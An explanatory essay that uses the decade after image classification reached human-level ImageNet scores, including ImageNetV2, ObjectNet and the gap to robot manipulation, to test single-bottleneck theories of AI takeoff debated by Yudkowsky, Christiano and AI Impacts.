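# Why solved image recognition did not bring robot labor, and what this says about single-bottleneck theories of AI takeoff

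## The claim that one missing piece holds AI back

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts, while timelines refer to how long it will be before advanced AI arrives. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, draws this distinction. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or a few years, though some writers use the word more narrowly. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom kept "fast" for a takeoff of minutes to days and called one of months or years "moderate". AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, describes Bostrom's scale as roughly the common usage.

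A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits its total output. A bakery limited by its one small oven won't bake more bread if it hires a second baker, but a second oven may double its output. According to single-bottleneck theories of AI, one missing capability holds AI back, and supplying it would cause a sudden, broad jump. If such a theory is right, the last systems before the jump will look unimpressive, so people will have little warning.

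Around 2015, computers matched a human tester at labeling photographs, and many people expected capable robots to follow soon. The decade since then is a test of single-bottleneck reasoning, because researchers had supplied an ability that robots lacked and can now check how much other progress in robotics followed.

### From the last gear to the takeoff debates

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, in a series of blog posts later collected in a book. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized their positions in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). By his account, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many machines over decades and no exact starting date, while Yudkowsky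 expected the change to take between hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

The image of a missing part comes from Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*. Yudkowsky wrote that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and that the gross anatomy of their brains is fairly similar, yet their abilities differ greatly. He took this as a sign that general intelligence has a critical threshold, and compared it to a machine whose power leaps "once the last gear is added".

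He offered this as "only a light suggestion", because the two lineages split long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation, and the difference could be the sum of a cascade of changes. Evolution also can't literally add a missing gear to an otherwise finished machine, because every ancestor of modern humans had to be a working animal. And the comparison might not apply to programs that people design.

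Yudkowsky put more weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the program that does its own thinking, than on the missing gear. He compared it to investing in bonds. If an investor holds a constant sum in bonds, the total return grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor puts the returns into more bonds, the investment grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to improve explosively, and thought a smooth middle course unlikely. Recursive self-improvement could produce a fast takeoff even if there is no missing gear, so evidence against the gear does not refute this argument.

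Ten years later, two texts argued for smoother progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI's large effects should begin before an overwhelmingly powerful AI exists. A slightly worse version of anything is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already change the world a great deal. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years.

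Christiano called this outcome a "slow" takeoff, which is misleading, since it would be faster than anything in economic history. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander remarked that the face of Mount Everest is also gradual and continuous, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model Alexander was discussing, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about speed than about whether AI will jump ahead without useful but less capable systems coming first. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

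*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which AI Impacts published in the same month as Christiano's essay, examines how often technologies advance in sudden jumps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrive in one advance. Chess programs jumped by a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare. AI Impacts had verified about five, and it found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception.

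More large jumps have been found since the 2018 review. Grace (2020) reported that an expanded search of 37 technological trends found ten events that each contributed more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more that each contributed between ten and a hundred years. The 2020 revision of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 53 smaller or less robust jumps besides the ten large ones. Because the group was looking for jumps, ten in 37 trends isn't an estimate of how common they are in technology generally. But the results make very large jumps look less unusual than the 2018 review suggested, and anyone arguing that progress is smooth has to account for that.

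In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage, then argued with Christiano in a chat channel (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He disputed the inference that a nearly complete technology has nearly the same effect as the complete one. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of a later system with all 20. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

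Christiano replied that sudden improvements are easier in areas where people have spent little, and he attributed sharp advances such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to low earlier investment. He expected that by the time AI is close to transforming the economy, the field will have absorbed trillions of dollars and few easy leaps will remain. His argument depends on how much competitors leave undone, and it would fail if the missing piece were something that spending would not uncover.

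### A deep secret, a missing gear or a payoff threshold

"One missing piece" can mean several things, and the arguments for and against the claim depend on which is meant. *Missing gear for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes three meanings. A deep secret is a large conceptual breakthrough, the principle on which intelligence rests. A missing gear is a small final part without which an otherwise complete machine does nothing useful. A payoff threshold is a level of ability above which the rewards jump, and reaching it requires no special part. Yudkowsky's writings are ambiguous about which of these he believes in, according to the wiki. His remarks about the secrets of computational neuroscience suggest a deep secret. But he also writes that a lead of seven days could decide everything, which suggests that the winner need not have made a great discovery that the others lack.

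Some people argue that intelligence has a deep secret, a simple idea that researchers may find in one step or a few. Because intelligence is enormously valuable, they expect each step to bring a huge gain. They also hold that evolution found the secret fairly quickly. AI Impacts, which calls this the "one algorithm" argument, replied that people have invented many simple things and that few of them produced large jumps. The argument could also point to steady progress, because researchers may already have the one algorithm in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. What remains would then mostly be gathering hardware, which usually accumulates steadily.

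Christiano added that past AI applications had owed relatively little to single insights. Yudkowsky's counterexamples included fission weapons, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold 2's ingredients were scattered around the field before DeepMind put them together. This suggests that DeepMind added skill in combining them, which is closer to the missing gear than to a deep secret.

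The best evidence for the missing gear comes from differences between brains. The wiki quotes Wei Dai, a participant in these debates, on the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann's brain must have been built much like a typical professor's, and it cannot have held independent improvements to many separate modules, so a few small changes in design may make a very large difference. The difference between chimpanzees and humans is a larger example.

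Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for life as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so a small change that would have made them far better at technology could go unused for millions of years. AI developers look for such changes and would adopt this one early, while the rest of the system was still weak. Alexander compared evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would not wait years to do this.

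A reader of the 2021 conversations defended Yudkowsky's picture with an analogy to a broken steam locomotive. People can push it at perhaps 1 kilometer an hour, and once the missing part is fitted, it accelerates to 100. It never cruises at 20, because people can't push it that fast and the working engine only passes through that speed on the way up. On this reading, Christiano's repeated questions about an intermediate stage of AI amount to asking when the locomotive will cruise at 20.

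The analogy is good, but it combines two claims. A finished engine stops if an engineer removes a valve, but the engineers who developed it had many versions that worked along the way. The first steam engines wasted most of their fuel and could only pump water. Thomas Savery, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt each improved on what came before, and only later could an engine move its own weight. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the first nuclear bombs destroyed cities despite being crude next to later ones. The power of a first working version depends on the physics, and prototypes need not be weak. Whether a worse version does any useful work therefore depends on the machine.

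With a payoff threshold, gradual improvement can suddenly become useful, without a secret or a missing gear. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve a little every year until one year they can reach the next island. The wiki also gives an example closer to AI, in which a system with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research but one with an IQ of 35 can take over some of the work. Language models are a real case. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the GPT series mostly continued an older trend on a standard test of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Another reader, Gwern, replied that no one could tell from that number at which level the models would become useful.

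AI Impacts replies to the threshold argument that large expected gains attract effort, which smooths the jump in value for money. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets flew at just over 500 meters a second than at just under, and makers can currently manage only 100. Knowing this, makers will work on the faster gun until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it arrives, bullet speed jumps, but the value buyers get for their money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern to some extent, since they brought a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

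AI Impacts itself called this a theoretical argument and said it did not know how well supported it was. The argument also requires that the makers know where the threshold lies, which the wiki marks as uncertain. Nobody would spend a hundred times as much to reach a particular speed without knowing that it was special. More effort must also be able to produce the missing speed. If the constraint is knowledge, extra money can't help until that knowledge exists.

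### When one repair produces a jump

Jumps of this sort occur in some machines but not in others, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a job needs five capabilities that fail independently, and the job fails if any one of them does. The chance of success is then the product of each capability's chance of working.

In the simplest case of a single missing piece, a machine needs five capabilities, four of which work 99% of the time and the fifth only 10%. It succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.10. Raising the fifth to 0.99 raises the probability of success to about 0.95, so an owner who had good reason to leave the machine unused can put it to work.

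Now suppose the other four capabilities each work only 60% of the time. The machine's success rate starts at about 0.01, and the same repair raises it to 0.13. The repair multiplies success by 9.9 in both machines, but the second would still be useless for nearly any paid job. Engineers can't work out which machine they have from the size of the improvement alone. They also need the success rates of the other four capabilities, and a severe bottleneck tends to hide those, because nobody learns much about how well a robot can place a cup on a shelf while it cannot find the cup.

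If engineers then raise the second machine's four remaining capabilities from 0.6 to 0.99, one at a time, its chance of success climbs from 0.13 to 0.21, 0.35, 0.58 and finally 0.95. The last repair brings the largest gain, whichever capability it fixes. Someone who saw only that repair would see one modest fix make a mediocre machine dependable, and might well conclude that this capability had been the missing piece all along.

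The puzzle about chimpanzees has the same structure. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks why other species lack even a rudimentary culture. Evolution may have failed to produce something useful, or culture may be of little use to an animal whose other abilities are not already close to human level. If the second explanation is right, the benefit of culture was multiplied by those other abilities, so it stayed small until they were high.

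Multiplication is the arrangement most favorable to a single-bottleneck theory. Many processes add up instead, and for these the relevant rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If a fraction p of the total time goes to one stage, and someone makes that stage s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a process has five stages that take an hour each, making one of them instantaneous cuts the total from five hours to four, so the process runs 1.25 times as fast. Making a second stage instantaneous raises the speedup to 1.67 times, a third to 2.5 and a fourth to 5. The remaining stages limit the speedup, so a very large gain requires speeding up nearly all the stages.

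Yudkowsky used this reasoning himself in 2021. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when design time is no longer the main obstacle to getting vaccines to people. He gave this as a reason why AI short of the threshold would leave little trace in economic statistics. Regulators and bureaucracies would absorb the gains until an AI appeared that could go around them. Both sides can therefore use Amdahl's law, which explains why partial automation disappoints but also allows a leap at the very end, when the last slow human stage is removed. *Takeoff speeds* had already addressed that possibility. Christiano expected that by the time people leave a process entirely, they will be adding only modestly to its output, so their departure will change little. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how horses left road transport.

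A third kind of threshold comes from feedback and requires no missing part. In a nuclear pile, each neutron sets off fissions that release more neutrons. The reaction dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but if each produces 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its starting size after 10,000 rounds. Yudkowsky used these two numbers against Christiano's claim that AI mediocre at improving itself will precede AI that is great at it. Alexander was unconvinced by the comparison, because AI has no equivalent of lost neutrons, and any system that can keep improving itself is in some sense already above the threshold. The example still shows that a smooth change in a component can have an abrupt effect on the whole if the output feeds back into the input. Image recognition lacks this feedback, because sorting photographs does not make a system better at building robots.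 Whether automated AI research creates such a loop is a separate question.

### What each version predicts

People who hold strong views on whether progress is smooth or sudden seldom change them over a single case. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that these intuitions come from how a researcher learned to do mathematics, and that clever people can usually reinterpret an observation to fit them. Alexander complained of "reference class tennis", in which one side cites the Industrial Revolution and the other responds with the atomic bomb. The history of robots could easily be used in the same way. Stating beforehand what each version of the claim predicts offers limited protection against this.

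Even a numerical prediction may settle little if it doesn't closely test the point in dispute. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that models from Google and OpenAI had each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The outcome favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. But gradual progress could produce this result just as well as a sudden jump could, and Christiano had already acknowledged in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had thought carefully enough about the question for the result to mean much.

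Suppose researchers remove a bottleneck that people had named. If it was the deep secret, the gains should be broad and quick. Abilities that nobody had worked on separately should improve together, methods that do without the discovery should fall far behind, and most of the remaining work should be adding computing power. If only the one ability improves, that is evidence that it was not the secret. A believer can reply that the real secret is still undiscovered, but must then admit that informed people could not identify the missing piece in advance. That is a reason to put less trust in a warning that the next breakthrough will be the decisive one.

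The claim that only one piece is missing makes a narrower prediction that is easier to check. Once that piece is supplied, existing machines should start doing jobs they used to fail at, in places that already have a use for them. This should take months or a few years and require no further inventions elsewhere. If engineers spend the following decade working on robot hands, reliability and installation, then other pieces were missing too.

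If there is a payoff threshold, measured ability may rise for years while almost nobody uses the machines, and then use may climb steeply without a leap in ability. Since this version of the claim fits both low use and a boom, it makes a definite prediction only when its supporters name the threshold in advance, such as the number of failures per hour below which an owner no longer needs a human attendant. If AI Impacts is right about effort, investors should also spend heavily before anyone reaches the threshold, the first machines above it should be expensive, and use should spread as the price falls.

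If there are many bottlenecks, fixing one stage should improve that stage a great deal and the whole system much less. People should then start complaining about the next weak part. Paid robot work should appear first in places that make the other stages easy, such as warehouses with flat floors and known boxes, and spread as the remaining parts improve. Progress may not stay slow, however. In the five-part machine, the final repair raised success from 0.58 to 0.95, so a large gain can come soon after a long run of small ones. An observer would have to measure each of the remaining parts to know whether a large gain was close.

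## How image classification reached human scores by 2015, and what the scores left out

Image classification means giving a photograph one label from a fixed list. From 2010 to 2017 the main contest in this task was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted under everyday nouns. The organizers picked 1,000 categories for the contest, including cowboy boots, coffee mugs and well over a hundred breeds of dog. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labeled pictures, and the organizers scored them on 100,000 others whose labels were kept secret. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the aim as estimating the content of photographs so that computers can retrieve and annotate them, which is a search engine task that involves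 no robot.

Each picture has one official label, even if it shows a desk, a laptop and a mug. To make up for this, the organizers allowed five guesses per picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the official label is not among the five. Top-1 accuracy counts only the top-ranked guess.

### How a network learns from labeled pictures

A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network slides small tables of weights, called filters, over this grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is zero over an evenly gray wall, and 3 × (200 − 10) = 570 over a vertical edge with brightness 10 on the left and 200 on the right. The filter therefore maps where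 the picture has edges of this kind.

Filters in the next layer run over these maps and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and curves. Later layers can respond to wheels or ears. Along the way the network shrinks the maps, so the exact place of a feature matters less and less. The last layer produces a score z for each of the 1,000 labels and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

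p(label i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_1000))

Nobody designs the filters by hand. The weights start out random, and for each training picture the program computes a loss L, which is −ln p for the correct label. If the network gives "coffee mug" a probability of 2% when the label is "coffee mug", the loss is 3.9, and at 90% it is 0.1. The program then works backward through the layers to find how the loss would change with each weight w, and moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers it:

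w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

After many passes through the 1.2 million pictures, the filters have become useful for telling the 1,000 categories apart.

This idea was decades old by 2012, but the web now supplied millions of labeled images, and graphics chips built for video games made training much faster, as the psychologist Michael Tarr explained to Roth (2017) in *Computer Vision Takes Off*. The 2010 winner, which used features designed by people, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet cut this to 16.4%, or 15.3% in a version trained on extra pictures, while the runner-up had about 26%. Google's GoogLeNet reached 6.7% in 2014. Microsoft's ResNet reached 3.57% in 2015, using 152 layers and shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. The organizers retired the classification contest after the winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction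 to Computer Vision* (2026).

On the narrow task of labeling images, the evidence seems to support a single-bottleneck theory quite well. Once a known design had enough data and computing power, it cut the error rate by about ten percentage points in one year, and its successors soon beat every other approach. The dispute is about how far the gain extended beyond labeling.

### Where the human score came from

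The 5.1% human error rate is one person's score. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, built a web page that showed a test picture beside all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each. He practiced on 500 pictures and then labeled 1,500 more, at about a minute each, though some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes. GoogLeNet's error rate on those 1,500 pictures was 6.8%.

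A second labeler, who practiced on only 100 pictures and then labeled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. So "human level" depended heavily on how much the person had practiced. It also depended on using one person instead of two. On the 204 pictures both people labeled, both were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

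In February 2015, Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below Karpathy's 5.1%. Karpathy's figure is based on 1,500 pictures, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way, and a lead of 0.16 points is too small to be meaningful. ResNet's 3.57%, later that year, is outside this range and supports the claim that a network beat one well-practiced person at this contest. The Microsoft researchers warned that their 4.94% result did not show machines to be better than people at recognizing objects in general.

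The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the totals. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted them by hand and attributed 37% of Karpathy's errors to fine distinctions such as dog breeds, and another 24% to not knowing that a category was on the list. Without these, his error would have been about 2%. These gaps in knowledge matter little for a robot that clears tables, which doesn't need to tell two terriers apart. About 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, such as a quill in someone's hand, and Karpathy made no mistakes of this kind. The network also had more trouble than he did with photo filters, drawings, toys and unusual viewpoints. Its errors on small objects and unusual viewpoints matter more for robots, which will often encounter both.

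In 2014, programs were still far from mastering the contest's harder task, which was to draw a box around every object from 200 categories. Even when Russakovsky and colleagues took the best entry from 2012 to 2014 for each category, the average precision for man-made objects was only 38.7%, where 100% means finding every object with no false alarms. For objects without surface texture, such as a plain white mug, it was 33.2%.

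### New photographs, lower scores

If networks had learned to recognize objects in general, they should do about as well on new photographs of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the procedure used to build the original test set as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and paid online workers to check them under the same instructions. The new test set, ImageNetV2, had 10,000 pictures. Every network did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72% in top-1 accuracy and from 96% to 90% in top-5, which was about where the field had stood five years before.

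An obvious suspicion is that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test pictures over the years. If so, later networks should have lost more, and some should have dropped in the ranking. Instead the ranking hardly changed, and new accuracy followed old accuracy along a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scored 80% on the old pictures would be expected to score 68.6% on the new ones. The line relating the two scores has a slope above 1, so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one, and the progress was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures from their pool. A small, unintended difference in how people selected photographs lowered the networks' scores by as much as years of progress had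 raised them.

People who post pictures online tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. To vary these conditions for *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid almost 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes, following instructions in an app on which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Seven people who tried to identify the objects got around 95% right.

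A 152-layer ResNet recognized 29% of the ObjectNet objects on its first guess, and less than 5% of the plates and pitchers, which a kitchen robot would need to recognize. Training its last layer on 16 ObjectNet pictures per category raised its overall accuracy to 45%, and 64 per category raised it only to 50%. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objected that Barbu's group had given the networks whole scenes with several objects in them, so the test measured finding an object as well as recognizing it. This is a fair criticism of the size of the drop, but a robot also gets whole scenes and has to find the objects in them.

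The lower scores on ImageNetV2 would matter less if people also found the new pictures harder. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this with five labelers, all co-authors, who trained for about two months. Each then labeled 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures. The team also replaced top-5 scoring, which is too lenient in places. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program can get any turtle picture right by naming all five. Instead, labelers and networks got one guess per picture, and any label that applied to the picture counted as right.

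| Accuracy with one guess | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Labeler C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Best network in 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| ResNet with 50 layers | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

The people's scores on the two sets differed by no more than one percentage point, while the networks' scores fell by 5 to 8 points. Even the best network, which had trained on a billion pictures from Instagram, showed this drop. By this measure all five people were also better than the networks of early 2015, so the announcements of superhuman vision were about five years early. All 72 networks that Shankar and colleagues had collected misclassified the same 27 pictures, one of which showed a cup. Of the ten pictures that all five people misclassified, nine showed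 dogs and one showed a monkey.

These gaps have since shrunk a great deal. The strongest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, learned from 5.4 billion captioned web pictures, plus video, and never trained on ImageNet's labels. It gets 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on the ObjectNet categories shared with ImageNet. The 40-point drop on household objects has disappeared. The model still loses about five points on ImageNetV2, but it scores well above the 74.6% that the 2019 trend line predicts for older networks with the same ImageNet score.

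Poor labels make it hard to say how much of the remaining gap is about vision. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the pictures needed more than one label. They also found many label errors in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed the mistakes that the best models were still recorded as making on ImageNet. It found that nearly half were not mistakes, and that 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

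Image recognition still relies on an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cropped pictures so that each contained exactly one labeled object, the best network's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. When they cropped tightly around the object, it fell to 58%. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, since a picture with several objects has several right answers. Tight crops may also be harder to classify because they are small and these networks are trained on whole photographs.

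Models now also do well on some visual questions that go beyond labels. In *AdaLoop* (2026), a test of 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws, folding and views of solid shapes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard versions. On versions unlike these, its score fell to 80.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. Even the best models still do worse under distribution shift, when the situations they are used in differ from those they were trained on.

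### A mug on a cluttered shelf

Suppose a robot has to take a mug from a crowded shelf. A perfect classifier outputs "coffee mug". From that label, the robot can infer that the object probably has a handle and may contain liquid, but not how to move its arm to pick it up.

A robot picking up a mug needs to know the mug's position in three dimensions. An object of width w at distance d appears f × w / d pixels wide, where f depends on the lens. If f is 600, an 8-centimeter mug at 80 centimeters appears 60 pixels wide, and so does a 10-centimeter mug at one meter. A robot that confuses the two closes its fingers 20 centimeters away from the mug. A depth sensor or a second view from another angle can determine the distance, but ImageNet labels don't include it.

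The robot also needs to determine which way the mug is turned and where its handle is. But a picture of a mug lying on its side has the same label as a picture of one standing up, so training on these labels rewards a network for giving the same answer to both. The network's inner layers may keep some of the information the robot needs, and engineers can train further networks to extract it, but this requires new data with new kinds of labels.

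Shape is a problem because the camera captures only the front of the mug, and perhaps half of that if a cereal box is in the way. Infants understand in their first months that a hidden object is still there. Katerina Fragkiadaki, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told Roth in 2017 that machines were very good at labeling but lacked this kind of reasoning.

A photograph does not show weight or friction. To hold a mug of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least m × g / (2μ), where g is 9.8 meters per second squared and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. With μ at 0.5, an empty mug of 350 grams needs 3.4 newtons per finger. Adding 300 grams of coffee raises this to 6.4 newtons, and if the glaze is also wet and μ falls to 0.25, it rises to nearly 13. A robot that used only the force needed for the empty mug would drop the full one, but the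 correct image label is "mug" for both.

The robot also has to distinguish objects it may push aside, such as the cereal box, from those it may not, such as the wine glass. And it should detect when an object is unfamiliar. The classifier described above can't do this, because its probabilities always add up to one over its 1,000 labels. Given a photo of a gadget that is not on the list, it still divides the full 100% among those labels, and may assign most of it to "coffee mug".

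In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) write that computer vision turns images into information, while robotic vision turns images into actions. A wrong label in a photo archive is a nuisance, but a robot that acts on one may break something or hurt someone. They therefore wanted networks to output numerical estimates of uncertainty that the robot's other systems could rely on. The scores from the leading networks at the time correlated with confidence but were not true probabilities.

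Robots also have some advantages over a program that gets one photograph. A robot sees a continuous stream of images, so it can collect evidence over time. It can also move its camera to look behind the cereal box, or move the box. Sünderhauf and colleagues noted that vision research made little use of these possibilities, which is unsurprising because the standard test consists of separate pictures taken by someone else.

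Photographs taken by people are also easier to classify than images from a robot's own cameras. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) tested networks already trained on ImageNet on images from the cameras of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, as a person held up everyday objects. Accuracy dropped significantly for every network. The networks tended to fail when the person moved the object away from the robot, because they had learned from photographs in which the object usually fills the frame.

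The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018) that many people seemed to think computer vision was solved, and that this was "nowhere near the truth". His main example was a vision system for cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People see at once that the sign is red and that speed limit signs aren't. Brooks explained that recognizing red is harder than it seems, because a red object in shadow may not produce red pixels, and the human brain corrects for the lighting without our noticing. The training pictures carried no information about this correction, and he doubted that networks would discover it by chance.

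The taped sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because somebody designed the tape to fool the network, and such cases reveal little about how often networks misread ordinary signs. Brooks's broader claim was right in 2018, as ObjectNet confirmed a year later, but by 2025 better models had made it mostly outdated for naming household objects. He is still right that seeing involves perhaps a hundred separate tricks, most of which no labeling contest measures.

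### A bottleneck or a proxy

There are two ways to read this history, with different consequences for single-bottleneck theories. The first is that recognition was a bottleneck, researchers removed it around 2015, and other bottlenecks then limited robots. The contest results support this reading, and so does the fact that the gains carried over almost point for point to new photographs. If this reading is right, the following decade was a fair test, and anyone who expected labeling alone to bring capable robots underestimated the number of bottlenecks.

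The other reading is that researchers solved only a proxy for the real bottleneck. People had treated labeling well-framed photographs as a stand-in for seeing, but a robot in a real kitchen still could not reliably recognize a plate. The results from ObjectNet and iCub favor this reading for the years up to about 2020. It gives the single-bottleneck theorist a defense, since nobody should expect a jump before the missing part is supplied. But, as with the deep secret, this defense concedes that informed people could not identify the missing part in advance, even in a field as well measured as this one.

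Both readings can also be true at different dates, with labeling solved in 2015, the recognition of household objects some years later, and seeing well enough to act later still or not yet. To help tell the readings apart, engineers can give a robot the exact position and shape of every object on the shelf, from a simulator or from markers stuck to the objects. If the robot then fetches the mug reliably, vision was what it lacked, but if it still drops the mug, better vision would not have been enough.

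## What was forecast for robots, and how many were installed

One of the clearest forecasts of a robot boom came from Gill Pratt, who had just run a robotics contest for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (Pratt, 2015) compared the state of robotics to the Cambrian explosion, when animals diversified rapidly about half a billion years ago. Pratt highlighted one of the many causes biologists have proposed, the evolution of vision, which would have made animals far better at hunting and finding mates.

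Pratt named many causes, although his analogy, taken alone, sounds like a single-bottleneck theory in which computers have just learned to see and robots should now diversify as animals did. Even in the analogy, vision would have helped only animals whose bodies could make use of it. He listed eight technologies that were improving quickly: computing performance, tools for designing and making mechanical parts, batteries, energy-efficient electronics, local wireless links, the internet, data storage and the world's total computing power. Two newer technologies would build on these. Deep learning would help robots apply what they had learned to new situations, and "cloud robotics" would let every robot learn from the experience of all the others. Robots would recall stored experiences, share them at high speed, practice in simulation and learn from people. Pratt thought this could start a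 cycle of explosive growth.

Pratt gave no date, and Jeremy Hsu's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* quotes his warning that "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict". But Pratt also wrote of a "pending robotics revolution" and discussed how people might earn a living after it, for example by owning robots or selling handmade goods. His own contest had asked robots to turn a valve, climb stairs and drive a car, so he knew how limited they were.

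Pratt's forecast had no date, so it can't have failed by December 2026. But his drivers weren't enough to set off a boom within a decade, even though computing, storage, networks and deep learning all improved enormously. Six of his eight technologies concern electronics, computing or communication, and none concerns robot hands or a sense of touch. Pratt now heads the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). He has since said that humanoid robots are advancing as their AI improves, but that weak reasoning, limited data and hype still hinder large-scale use, according to TRI's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*.

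Other optimists disagreed with Pratt about the main cause or about what kind of machine to expect. TIME's July 2015 opinion piece *The Cloud Will Be the Key to Our Robotic Future* put networking first. The writer Martin Ford, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, expected a nearly limitless number of specialized applications in the near term, not general-purpose robots. None of these forecasts relied on image recognition alone, so the robot record is a test of what people loosely expected from a breakthrough in vision, not of a theory that a leading roboticist had spelled out.

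### Forecasts about jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, one of the most widely cited forecasts of automation. They estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Their model included three bottlenecks, which were perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They measured the first by how much an occupation requires nimble fingers, skilled hands or work in cramped spaces. They expected automation to spread first through transport, offices and factories, then slow down while engineers worked on the bottlenecks.

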